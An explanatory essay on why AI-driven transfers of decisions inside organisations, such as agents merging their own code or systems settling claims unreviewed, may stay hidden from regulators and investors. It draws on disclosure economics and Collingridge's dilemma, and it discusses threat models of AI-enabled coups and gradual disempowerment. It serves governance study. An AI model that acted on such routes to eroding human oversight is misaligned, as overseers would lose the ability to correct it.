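# Why AI-driven change inside organisations may stay invisible to outsiders until late

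## The claim and the terms it uses

Many kinds of organisations now hand work to AI systems, and some also hand over decisions. Regulators, investors, customers and other outsiders usually notice such a change through an event, such as a product launch, a layoff announcement or a public failure. Several writers on AI governance argue that the change can go a long way without producing such an event, and that people who wait for one will have lost much of their power to intervene. Most of this writing is about the companies that build AI models, though the reasoning applies in principle to a bank or a hospital too.

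When a company puts an AI system on the market, users report on it, researchers analyse it, the press covers it and competitors examine it, as Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. None of this happens when a team changes how it approves its own code. In late August 2025, a few engineers at OpenAI began to build a software product with Codex, the company's coding agent, under a rule that people would write none of the code. Normally, a colleague reads each proposed change (a "pull request") before it joins the shared code. Lopopolo (2026) writes in *Harness engineering* that the team moved almost all of that reading to other agents. "Humans may review pull requests, but aren't required to," and Codex often merged its own changes.

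About 1,500 pull requests went through in five months. The team grew from three engineers to seven over that time, so a count of staff would have misled outsiders. The product had hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some testers outside, but testers could see only what the product did, not who had approved the last change to it. The public account appeared on 11 February 2026, about five and a half months after the first code went in, because OpenAI chose to publish it. The case is modest. Engineers still set priorities, wrote acceptance criteria and checked outcomes, and the one decision that had moved away from them was whether a change was good enough to go in. Lopopolo also warns against assuming that the method would work elsewhere without similar investment.

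### Use, replacement and transfer

Outsiders easily confuse a transfer of decisions to AI with two other changes, the use of AI and the replacement of staff. Suppose an insurer buys an AI system for its claims department. If claims handlers use it to summarise files and draft letters, the insurer is using AI. If the insurer then dismisses a third of the handlers because the rest work faster, it has replaced staff. In both cases, a person still decides every claim. If the insurer instead keeps all its handlers but lets the system settle claims below £2,000 without human review, it has transferred decisions. Replacement shows up in payroll records and sometimes in the news, and use shows up in surveys and software contracts. A transfer of decisions may show up only on a settings page and in the department's working habits.

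Figures from AI developers are ambiguous in the same way. In an account of a talk about how its engineers work, OpenAI reports that Codex reviews every internal pull request and that more than 92% of technical staff have adopted it. These figures measure use, and would be the same whether a person approved each change after Codex reviewed it or nobody else read it at all.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and development, and it measures use, replacement and transfer separately. Staff surveys measure use, and the number of researchers employed measures replacement. For transfer, the paper suggests asking what part AI played in each high-stakes decision, such as one about a training run or a release. It also suggests keeping "permission lists" of the actions that AI systems may take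 with a given level of human approval, or with none. A permission list is about the most direct record of transferred decisions an organisation could keep, but outsiders would have to ask for it.

Delegation means handing an AI system a decision or task that a person used to handle, with less human review than before. For example, an engineer who has Codex write her functions is only using AI while she reads each one line by line, as she would a colleague's, and starts delegating when she stops reading them.

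In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research group Epoch AI uses its own judgement to rate how far individual AI research tasks are delegated to AI, on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 2, the AI assists, while a person mostly leads the work and reviews everything. At level 3, the AI does large chunks of the task, but a person still makes the decisions. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". At level 5, it works with little or no human involvement. A person formally keeps the decision up to level 4 but may lose it in practice earlier, because approving an output does not require understanding it, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding a process and exercising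 informed control over it, and approval without understanding meets neither condition. An organisation can therefore truthfully report that a human approves everything even after decisions have in effect passed to the AI.

### Outsiders and their levers

An outsider is anyone with a stake in an organisation but no routine access to its internal workings. Some staff may also be outsiders to a particular change. The engineers on the OpenAI team were insiders to the change they made, but a colleague in another department may have known no more about it than a customer did.

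Legislators and regulators hold the lever of law, which lets them require disclosure, attach conditions to a practice or forbid it. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Investors hold capital. Their options include voting on shareholder resolutions, replacing the board, selling their holdings and suing, according to research summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. Workers hold labour, since they can bargain or leave. According to the same research, they can also affect the design and use of AI systems directly and influence management. Customers hold custom, the power to buy elsewhere, and a large corporate customer has more of it than a private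 one. Journalists and campaigners hold publicity.

Using one lever, such as publicity, can prompt the use of another, such as law. In November 2026, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for an Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, about systems the public had never seen. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* collected the reactions, including a call from Representative Greg Casar of Texas for Democrats to prioritise oversight of AI laboratories. The publicity had reached lawmakers, though a call for oversight is still some way from a statute.

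Investors and customers can respond to a company's practices only if they know about them. A pension fund, for example, cannot sell its shares over a practice it has never heard of. *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* (2023) similarly argues that members of the public could steer AI companies through what they buy and invest in, but only if they have information they can trust.

Holding a lever is different from having leverage. Leverage is the share of an unwanted outcome that outsiders could still prevent by acting at a given time. If H is the harm that would follow with no action, and H(t) the harm that would remain if outsiders acted at time t, then

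leverage at time t = 1 − H(t)/H.

Suppose the insurer's system would wrongly refuse 1,000 claims over a year. A rule would prevent 800 of those refusals if it took effect in January, but only 200 if it took effect in September. Leverage therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.2, although the regulator's legal powers don't change.

Entrenchment is the process by which a practice becomes hard to reverse because other things depend on it. The OpenAI team, for example, arranged its code and documents mainly for Codex to read. To go back to checking every change, its engineers would have to learn roughly a million lines of code that none of them had written.

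### What outsiders can know, and when

Internal deployment means the use of an AI system for real work inside the organisation that developed it, whether or not the developer also releases it. Some definitions are narrower. Kwon and Casper count only systems available exclusively within the developing organisation, as does *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Apollo Research's report on the subject (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) drops the word "exclusively" because a model that does sensitive work inside a laboratory may also be on sale, but it limits the term to tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or infrastructure. The wider reading suits the question of who decides. On the narrow reading, the OpenAI team would not count because Codex is a public product,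 and a model would drop out of the category on the day of its release even if its work inside the company continued unchanged.

The boundary also matters legally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats whether the European Union's main AI law applies to internal deployment as an open question. The term "internal deployment" applies only to AI developers, so a hospital that buys a diagnostic system and stops checking its results has delegated but has not deployed the system internally. Much of the literature covers only frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

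Information asymmetry means that insiders know things that outsiders need for a decision but cannot check for themselves. According to Kwon and Casper, regulators cannot reliably find out on their own which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. They depend on what companies choose to disclose. Much of that comes as self-reports, which are figures that an organisation measures and publishes about itself without an independent check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives one reason outsiders can hardly do without them: public benchmarks measure what a model can do, but cannot show how much it speeds up AI development inside a company. But Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that, under their own disclosure proposals, people without access to the internal systems can rarely confirm what a developer reports.

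An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor with continuing access to a developer's staff, systems and internal models. In October 2026, Anthropic gave this kind of access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the stated aim was to narrow the gap between what the company knows about its models and what its assessors know. How much of that knowledge reaches everyone else depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

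Visibility lag is the time between a change inside an organisation and the moment a given outsider can know of it. The lag varies because some outsiders can find out more than others. In the OpenAI case, it was at most five and a half months for the general public, and shorter if agents took over the reviewing partway through the project. An embedded evaluator might have known within days.

Knowing that a model exists is also different from knowing what a company does with it. In *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026), Brinton compared the models that Anthropic's staff could use with those open to the public, and put the internal ones ahead by an average of about 5 points on a capability index between late February and late September. This gap in capability doesn't directly show who makes decisions. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*,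 proposes a rule that would close much of the gap by barring any model from helping to build its successor until the public had had it for at least 90 days. Outsiders would then know the model, but would still have to find out which decisions the company had handed to it.

### The argument in four premises

1. Important change happens inside organisations first. People hand tasks and decisions to AI systems before any public event marks the handover.
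2. Signs of the change reach outsiders late, or after insiders have filtered them.
3. Outsiders' leverage falls in the meantime.
4. So a policy of waiting for visible evidence acts too late.

Premise 4 is the conclusion, and it depends on how long the lag is and how fast leverage falls, as well as on premises 1 to 3 being true. If the lag is three months and leverage barely falls in that time, waiting does little harm. Comparing the two requires a timing model. "Too late" also implies a comparison with acting sooner, which has its own drawbacks, such as rules against changes that never happen.

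Evidence for premise 1 has to come from sources that record change inside an organisation, such as surveys, payroll records, company disclosures and inspections. Payroll records and layoff notices show replacement, but would not have revealed the OpenAI team's case at all. Surveys on whether firms have adopted AI show use. An inspector who can read a permission list and talk to staff has a chance of seeing transfer.

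Premise 2 is about when a change happens and when outsiders discover it. Historical cases help because historians can often date both. Incidents and leaks also provide both dates, but only for matters that came to light. Legal reporting duties limit the lag for the authority that receives the reports, provided that companies comply and the duty covers the change. Economic theory can explain why insiders keep information to themselves, but it cannot measure how long they do so.

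The evidence for premise 3 is theory about entrenchment and, again, history, where one can ask what an earlier intervention would have saved. Scenarios illustrate how the sequence in the first three premises could unfold, but they cannot establish that it is happening. Premise 4 rests only on the evidence for the other three and on what is known about the downsides of acting early.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, outsiders will see few signs of change for some time, but they will also see few if not much has changed. A lack of visible signs is therefore weak evidence of whether change has happened, unless somebody was in a position to look. Anybody can look at open-source software. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that code output had risen while human review comments per line had fallen. Fewer comments do not prove that people had stopped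 making decisions, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and write nothing. The researchers needed no one's permission to make this measurement, but they could not repeat it on a company's private code.

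## Why information about automation stays inside an organisation

Premise 2 is that signs of change reach outsiders late, or after insiders have filtered them. This needs explaining, because companies also have reasons to talk about their use of AI. Since the 1970s, economists have modelled when people who know something will share it with people who don't. Most of these models concern managers, sellers and investors, but they apply to automation with few changes, and some predict openness.

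### Hidden action and hidden information

Ross (1973) defined an agency relationship as one in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) in some set of decisions. An employee acts for an employer, and a company's managers act for its shareholders. Like a principal, a regulator depends on conduct that it cannot watch, although it is not a principal in the strict sense.

The textbook chapter *Moral Hazard* (1999) distinguishes two forms of this difficulty. With hidden action, two parties know the same things when they sign a contract, but one then does something the other cannot observe. With hidden information, one party knows a fact that the other does not. An insurer that quietly lets an AI system settle claims below £2,000 without review has taken a hidden action. If its managers later learn that the system refuses one valid claim in fifty, they also hold hidden information.

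Outsiders who infer a hidden action from its results can be misled. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives an example in which an agent's effort lies between 0 and 0.9, luck adds either 0 or 1, and the principal sees only the total. A total of 1.0 must mean good luck and no effort, while a total of 0.1 must mean bad luck and some effort, so the higher total is evidence of less effort. Similarly, an insurer could be handling claims faster because its staff are better trained or because they no longer open the files.

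Outsiders can infer from results whether a task has been automated only if automation changes how likely those results are. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that an insurer's staff have stopped checking small claims and left them to an AI system. Complaints jump in 20% of quarters when staff check claims and in 30% when they don't. After one jump, the regulator should raise its estimate to 0.3/(0.2 + 0.3), or 60%. But if the AI system makes exactly as many mistakes as the staff did, complaints jump equally often either way, and the estimate stays at 50% however many quarters of data the regulator collects. Outsiders who watch only outcomes will therefore mostly find the transfers of decisions that go wrong, because those that work well leave little trace in results.

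### The unravelling result

Outsiders who cannot infer what a company does can still ask why it has not told them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a silent seller has an empty box. Knowing this, the seller states the true number, a result economists call "unravelling".

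Suppose three insurers have each automated part of their claims work, and each firm's value depends on how well its staff check the AI system. Firm A is worth £100 million, firm B £50 million and firm C £30 million. Investors know these three values but not which firm has which.

- If all three stay silent, investors value each at the average, £60 million. A can do better by proving how good its checks are, so it discloses and rises to £100 million.
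- Investors now know that a silent firm is B or C, and value it at £40 million. B discloses and rises to £50 million.
- Only C is left. Investors value it at £30 million whether it says anything or not.

Milgrom's general proof uses the same idea. No firm accepts a valuation below what it could prove. But valuations must be right on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high, and every firm ends up with its true value. Full disclosure doesn't require competition. It follows even in Grossman's model, where the seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, which should be the best case for keeping quiet.

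If this held for automation, premise 2 would be doubtful. Outsiders could treat a company's silence about who approves its decisions as an admission that the answer is unfavourable, so companies with anything better to report would report it quickly.

### Where unravelling breaks down

Disclosure may cost money. If proving the quality of its checks costs each insurer £30 million, A still discloses, because the £70 million it keeps is more than the £60 million it would get if everyone stayed silent. B would keep only £20 million by disclosing, so it stays silent alongside C, and investors value both at £40 million, which is too low for B and too high for C. *Disclosing to informed traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2021) finds the same pattern in a fuller model. When investors know that the manager is informed, the manager discloses only sufficiently good news.

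The main drawback of disclosing automation is probably what else it would reveal. A published permission list would show competitors how a company works and show attackers which actions nobody checks. Still, OpenAI published its account of the Codex team in some detail. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the size of disclosure costs can lead firms to disclose unfavourable news systematically. Banerjee and colleagues find that more public information can make voluntary disclosure more likely, so an outside report on one company might prompt others to disclose.

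Outsiders may also not know whether the company has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, uses this uncertainty to explain why managers can withhold facts that would cost them nothing to release. Suppose there is an even chance that each insurer has never measured how well its staff check the system, and so has nothing to disclose. There are then six equally likely cases (three firms, each measured or not). If only an A that has measured discloses, the other five cases produce silence, and the average value across them is £52 million. Firm B is worth £50 million, so it prefers to stay silent even if it has measured. C is valued at £22 million more than it is worth because investors can't tell whether a silent firm has measured.

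The excuse of not having measured weakens as more firms measure. In the example, B starts to disclose once investors put the chance that a firm has not measured below 40%. A rule that made insurers measure, but not publish, could therefore lead to some disclosure. At present, the excuse is plausible for automation. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986), Dye notes that managers acquire private information by reading and drafting budgets. A budget shows what a company spends on AI software, but not which decisions people have stopped making.

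Claims about automation are also hard to prove. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that unravelling depends on antifraud law strong enough to keep sellers truthful. A court can only punish a lie that someone can identify. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anybody can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. An insurer's claim that a person oversees every decision is closer to the doctor's. All three insurers can make it without risking punishment, so investors learn nothing from it and go on valuing each at £60 million.

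Grossman offers a partial remedy, the warranty. A car's build quality is hard to verify, but its breakdowns are easy to verify, and a maker of bad cars cannot afford to guarantee against them. An insurer could similarly promise to pay £500 to every customer whose valid claim it refuses. Outsiders would then learn something about error rates, provided that customers discover the errors. They would not learn who decides the claims, and the promise would not cover harms that nobody can trace to a particular decision.

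Even checkable facts can give a selective picture. Milgrom's full-disclosure result requires the buyer to detect that the seller is holding something back. In his model, when the buyer can absorb only a few of the available facts, the seller reports the most favourable ones. The buyer expects this and assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported, so the buyer isn't fooled but still doesn't know what the rest are. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) applies the point to AI products, where a developer can curate its voluntary model cards (short documents describing a model) and benchmark results, and can profit from omissions when no enforceable rule prevents them. A company that reports the share of code its AI writes but omits the share that no person reads fits this pattern.

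The insurers' example also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good news, which is often not true of automation. Investors may welcome a claims department that runs without people, while customers and the regulator may not. A public statement reaches all of them, so silence is ambiguous. A firm may stay silent because it has automated very little and doesn't want investors to know, or because it has automated a great deal and doesn't want the regulator to know.

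### What is particular to AI

These failures would apply to any private fact about a company. Handing decisions to AI adds other difficulties, and the first is that an organisation's formal records may not show the change. An organisation chart shows who reports to whom, and a claims manager keeps the same title and legal responsibility after the system starts settling small claims. When a company moves decisions to another department or an outside contractor, it usually has to redraw the chart or sign a contract that names the work. It doesn't have to do either when it changes an approval threshold in software it already uses.

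Organisation charts do change, though. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, cite research by Babina and colleagues, who used CVs and job advertisements to show that hierarchies flatten as firms adopt AI, with more junior workers and fewer middle managers. The researchers found this from outside the firms, but a flatter hierarchy is only a sign of adoption. It doesn't show whether the remaining managers still decide everything or much less.

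Managers may not know how much work has been automated either. An organisation is a chain of agency relationships, and each level can take actions that the level above doesn't see. Some employees hand work to an AI system without telling anyone. A chief executive who signs a statement about the company's use of AI may therefore be honestly reporting what she has been told. This makes Dye's excuse, that managers don't have the information, more believable to outsiders. It also means that managers' account may be incomplete even if they disclose everything they know.

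Ferreira and Li model the top of this chain, where a chief executive sometimes finds a deal that she cannot assess. She can ask the board, whose advice is better than an AI system's, but asking reveals that she cannot assess the deal herself, and an independent board may replace her. She can instead ask the AI system, which is private and costs almost nothing, but then the board never learns that there was a deal to discuss. Shareholders respond by choosing a friendlier board, which is less likely to dismiss her, so that she keeps asking the board for advice. Information still reaches the board, but the board monitors less and the chief executive becomes harder to remove. Giving directors their own AI tools weakens the effect, and reverses it only if the tools improve the directors' skills more than the chief executive's.

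This model has a single director and two periods, and it isn't backed by data. Real shareholders may adjust a board's independence less precisely than the model assumes, and more would then stay hidden than it predicts. Ferreira and Li also describe a model by Chen and Han (2026) that reaches a similar conclusion through a different mechanism. In that model, AI gives a biased chief executive more precise information to act on, which worsens the conflict with shareholders. In both models, AI can reduce a board's control over management, so outsiders, who usually know less than the board, can hardly count on it to inform them.

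### Fewer witnesses

Much of what outsiders learn about an organisation comes from people who worked there. Automation can reduce the number of people who saw what happened and could refuse to take part, tell a journalist or testify in court. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the most extreme version of this argument. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and each of them can refuse. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal to one person would not need their consent. The paper adds that a project could develop new weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle. It says these risks depend on AI far more capable than what existed when it was written, in April 2025.

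Replacing the people who might report a practice takes less capable AI than replacing the people needed for a coup. Suppose each person who knows of a practice has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 50 such people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. With five, it is about 10%. Real people influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative, but the chance of exposure falls steeply once a group gets small.

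Automation can leave fewer employees able to explain a company's decisions, even if nobody loses a job. A claims handler who no longer reads small claims, for example, cannot tell a court why the company refused a particular one. Whistleblower law can protect employees who report what they saw, but it does not help when no employee saw the decision. Replacing staff may help outsiders for a while, because people who have just lost their jobs know how the old process worked and have less reason to protect the company.

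The argument has two limits. First, whoever sets up the system knows what it may decide. All seven engineers on OpenAI's Codex team knew that agents were approving code, even though the individual approvals had few witnesses. Second, software keeps logs, which may be more complete than a handler's memory. These logs are useful to outsiders only if the company keeps them and someone with the authority to demand them knows to ask.

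### What pushes information out

Companies often have a reason to overstate their use of AI. Saying they use it can attract capital, customers and staff, and once everyone expects a modern company to use AI, the claim brings some credit even if little has changed. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) examined filings with the US securities regulator by companies that had been in the S&P 500 share index at some point between 2017 and 2025. He counted passages about AI and separated out those in which a company said it was already using a particular AI technology for a particular purpose.

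| Passages about AI | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All, per 100 filings | 29.3 | 185.4 |
| Describing current use, per 100 filings | 7.6 | 24.9 |
| Share describing current use | 25.8% | 13.5% |

Karasan found that reports of actual use more than tripled, but talk about AI grew about twice as fast. Nearly all of the extra talk was general or unclear, and the share about plans and pilots hardly changed. He used a language model to sort 26,279 passages, then corrected its totals with 1,000 annotated ones because the model missed almost half of the reports of use. He does not conclude that companies were lying, since a warning about the risks of AI also counts as talk and he cannot tell from his data whether a company's statements match its practice. He cites other studies, on "AI washing", that compare companies' statements with their AI investment or hiring and find that the two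 diverge.

Boasting therefore helps outsiders learn sooner that a company uses AI, though it also produces a lot of noise. It reveals much less about what the company has delegated to AI. One of Karasan's examples of a statement that qualifies as a report of use is that a company uses machine learning to route customer requests, which doesn't tell an outsider whether anybody checks where the requests go. Passages about AI also rose by about 60% in 2023, while reports of use stayed flat until 2024, so anyone who measured change by the amount of talk would have seen a surge before companies reported one.

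Staff who change jobs take with them knowledge of how their last employer worked, even if they signed confidentiality agreements. Competitors are likely to benefit first, because they hire these staff. This can still help the public indirectly, because once several rivals know a secret, it is harder to keep and they have less reason to protect it.

Large computing sites are difficult to hide because they need land, buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can get an early idea of a frontier developer's capacity. But outsiders can't tell from the sites whether the machines are serving customers, training a model or doing the work of the developer's own researchers. Davidson and colleagues therefore ask developers to share information about how they use their computing power.

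AI may also make organisations easier to watch. In *AI Makes It Hard to Hide and Harder to Stay Safe* (United Nations University, September 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala argues that hiding gets harder as checking becomes cheaper and more continuous. A buyer can combine a used car's service history with its insurance records and sensor data, and an analyst can compare a company's statements with what moves through its factories and ports. This is a fair objection to any claim that information asymmetry must grow, but it depends on outsiders having the data. Shippers and customs officers keep records of goods, while only the insurer has a record of an approval inside its claims department. Marwala also expects responsibility to become harder to assign even as conduct becomes easier to see, because the developer, the vendor and the manager can each blame another.

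### When each side should win

Companies are likely to be open about a change when it is easy to check and the people they want to impress would welcome it. A new data centre and an AI product that customers can try both meet these conditions. If a change is welcome but hard to check, companies will talk about it a lot and outsiders will learn little. Karasan's figures show roughly this pattern for AI in general.

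Whether a company discloses an unwelcome change depends more on what outsiders know about the information it holds. If a regulator knows that an insurer measures its error rate, and could verify the figure, refusing to share it looks bad, so the insurer has a reason to disclose it. The insurer can safely say nothing if nobody outside knows whether the figure exists. Delegating decisions about customers, patients or staff to AI will often be unwelcome to them and hard to verify, and it requires no new building that outsiders could see.

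Frontier AI developers have reasons both to disclose and to withhold information about their automation. They gain from advertising how much work their models do, and outsiders can learn something from their computing sites, competitors and former staff. Theory suggests that they will often report how much they use AI but say much less about which decisions no longer need a person. An ordinary hospital or insurer has fewer reasons to boast about its internal processes and fewer outsiders watching it, so changes there could well take longer to become visible, even though the technology is less advanced.

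## Why outsiders may lose leverage while evidence accumulates

Premise 3 is that outsiders' leverage falls before they learn of a change. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, made the best-known argument for this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

### Collingridge's dilemma

People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reconstructs Collingridge's argument that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) quotes his short version, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

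Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later the effects were obvious, but roads, suburbs and oil refineries had grown up around the car, and changing it meant changing them too.

According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology's effects are unknown early on because they show only once people deploy it and build it into social and economic life. In 1908 nobody had the knowledge to forecast smog, and no law could have produced it. When an organisation delegates decisions to AI, however, people inside it may already have some of the knowledge that outsiders lack. An insurer's managers, for example, may know within a month which claims nobody reads any more. Outsiders may therefore stay ignorant of such facts for longer than they need to,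 but this ignorance is also easier to cure, because a law can make a company report what it already knows. Collingridge's original problem remains for the longer-term effects, since even the managers don't know what five years of unread claims will do.

### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma. He advised people to accept that they will make mistakes and to prefer "corrigible" decisions. On his definition, which Croy quotes, a decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage and is cheap to put right.

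Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* sets out the strategies Collingridge derived from this, several of which would suit an insurer. It could keep its options open by leaving some small claims with human handlers. It could limit its fixed costs by renting the AI system by the month instead of rebuilding the department around it. It could also choose arrangements in which an error has little effect on the final result, such as letting the system approve claims but not refuse them.

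Other strategies concern the people who make the plans. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy policy, in which planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand then grows as forecast. He was also wary of relying on a few experts. In the 1930s the threshold for safe lead exposure came to be based on the findings of one leading authority, Robert Kehoe, and it was wrong. Collingridge also distrusted large projects with long lead times and specialised infrastructure, because they are slow and expensive to correct if the original decision was wrong, though they can be economical if it was right.

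Croy mainly objects that corrigibility costs money. An insurer that keeps fifty handlers in reserve has to pay them, and it can't judge whether fifty is too many without some idea of how often the system will fail and how badly. Collingridge held that nobody can predict this early on, so his advice can't be used to decide how much corrigibility to pay for. Croy answers that people can usually predict something. They could foresee the effects of the electric car in 1990 much better than those of the petrol car in 1908. He recommends always keeping some of the options under development corrigible, but doesn't require it of all of them.

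Nearly all these strategies are for insiders, not outsiders, to choose. The insurer decides whether to keep its handlers, and competition gives it reasons not to. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge never explained how less powerful outsiders could gain influence over such decisions.

### How a practice becomes hard to reverse

Suppose the insurer's AI system has settled all claims below £2,000 for some years, and a regulator now wants people to go back to reviewing them. What would make that difficult?

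One obstacle is the loss of skills. The handlers who used to read small claims have moved to other work or left, and newer staff never learned to do it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that this loss can begin before a firm automates anything. Once a task looks likely to go to AI, firms have less reason to train people for it and people have less reason to learn it, and the resulting shortage of skill makes automation more attractive. They call this "anticipatory disinvestment". *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends the reasoning to public institutions in a future with AI as generally capable as people. It argues that as officials delegate more, they lose their own abilities, until nobody is competent to contest the AI systems' decisions. A regulator that orders human review in the first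 year gets experienced reviewers, but if it waits until the fifth year, it may get people who just click "approve". Firms can train new reviewers, but that takes time, and the harm continues meanwhile.

Customers and suppliers may also have reason to oppose an order to restore human review. Garages may have come to rely on payment within minutes, and brokers may sell policies on the promise of it, so the order would hurt them as well as the insurer. The insurer in turn depends on whoever supplies its AI system. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that if AI displaces human labour, society could come to depend economically on a small number of firms whose interests differ from its own. If rivals have also cut their claims staff, an insurer that restores review on its own would spend more on handling each claim than they do, so the regulator would have to require review across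 the whole industry at once.

AI systems can work too fast for people to review all their decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely, and suggest that financial markets might move too quickly for human participants. If the insurer's system settles 5,000 claims a day and a person can review 40, full review takes 125 people. A faster system also makes more decisions in each month of the visibility lag. But speed can also help with correction. The insurer can lower the system's limit from £2,000 to £200 in an afternoon, and the new limit applies to the next claim, whereas changing the habits of a hundred handlers might take a year.

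### Institutions that need people's work

People can also lose leverage across a whole society. *Gradual Disempowerment* observes that economies and states mostly give people a good deal of what they want. Voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that another part, perhaps the larger one, is that institutions need people's work. Wages have made up about 60% of US economic output for more than a century. States have needed educated workers and willing soldiers, and the paper follows the historian Charles Tilly in treating this need as a major reason they became more responsive to their citizens. The effect is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that didn't need people's work.

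If AI did most of the work, people could keep their right to vote while institutions had less reason to respond to what they want. Workers would be affected early. Claims handlers can put pressure on an insurer by threatening to strike while it needs them to settle claims, but the threat would carry little weight once an AI system settles nearly all claims.

A change in where tax revenue comes from could weaken citizens' position in a similar way. States funded mainly by oil, which political scientists call "rentier states", depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that taxes on AI profits might have the same effect. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and concludes that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after people who no longer earn much. The comparison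 has limits, since Norway has large oil revenues and a responsive democracy. Redistribution doesn't remove the problem, because people who live on state payments depend on the state more than it depends on them.

Lobbying can weaken outsiders' leverage even in the near term. Suppose a rule on claims review would save a million customers £5 each and cost the insurer £5 million. The insurer has good reason to hire lobbyists, while no customer has reason to do more than sign a petition. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, trace this point to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation often ends up serving the firms it covers. As a firm saves more through automation, it has more to protect and more money to spend on lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence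 both public policy and attitudes to smoking. Stigler's argument also gives reason for caution about early rules, because established firms may shape them to keep out competitors.

These pressures can reinforce each other. Profits pay for lobbying that keeps rules weak, and weak rules allow more automation and profit. At the extreme, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people could keep formal authority after losing any effective influence. The paper applies this concern only to cases where people have permanently lost the means to revise arrangements, not to every task that AI takes over.

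The evidence for these claims is uneven. Skills, customers and speed can constrain a regulator dealing with a single insurer, perhaps within a few years. The argument about tax rests on an analogy and applies only if AI replaces a large part of a country's workforce. Neither Collingridge's argument nor *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a rate at which leverage falls.

### A model of when to act

A small model illustrates how the visibility lag and the loss of leverage interact. Its round numbers do not describe any real company. In the model, outsiders suspect that a change inside an organisation may be harmful.

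- The probability that it is harmful is p = 0.2.
- If it is harmful and nobody acts, the harm is H = 100.
- Acting costs C = 10, whether or not the change is harmful.
- The truth becomes visible after T years.
- Leverage starts at 1 and halves every two years, so after T years it is 2<sup>−T/2</sup>.

If outsiders act now, they prevent an expected harm of 20 at a cost of 10, for a net gain of

pH − C = 10.

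If they wait, they act only if the change proves harmful. They then pay C only in that case, but prevent only the share of the harm that is still preventable. Their expected gain is

p(H × 2<sup>−T/2</sup> − C).

| Years until the truth is visible (T) | Leverage left | Gain from waiting | Gain from acting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 14.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 12.1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 9.9 | 10 |
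| 2 | 0.50 | 8.0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 5.1 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 1.5 | 10 |

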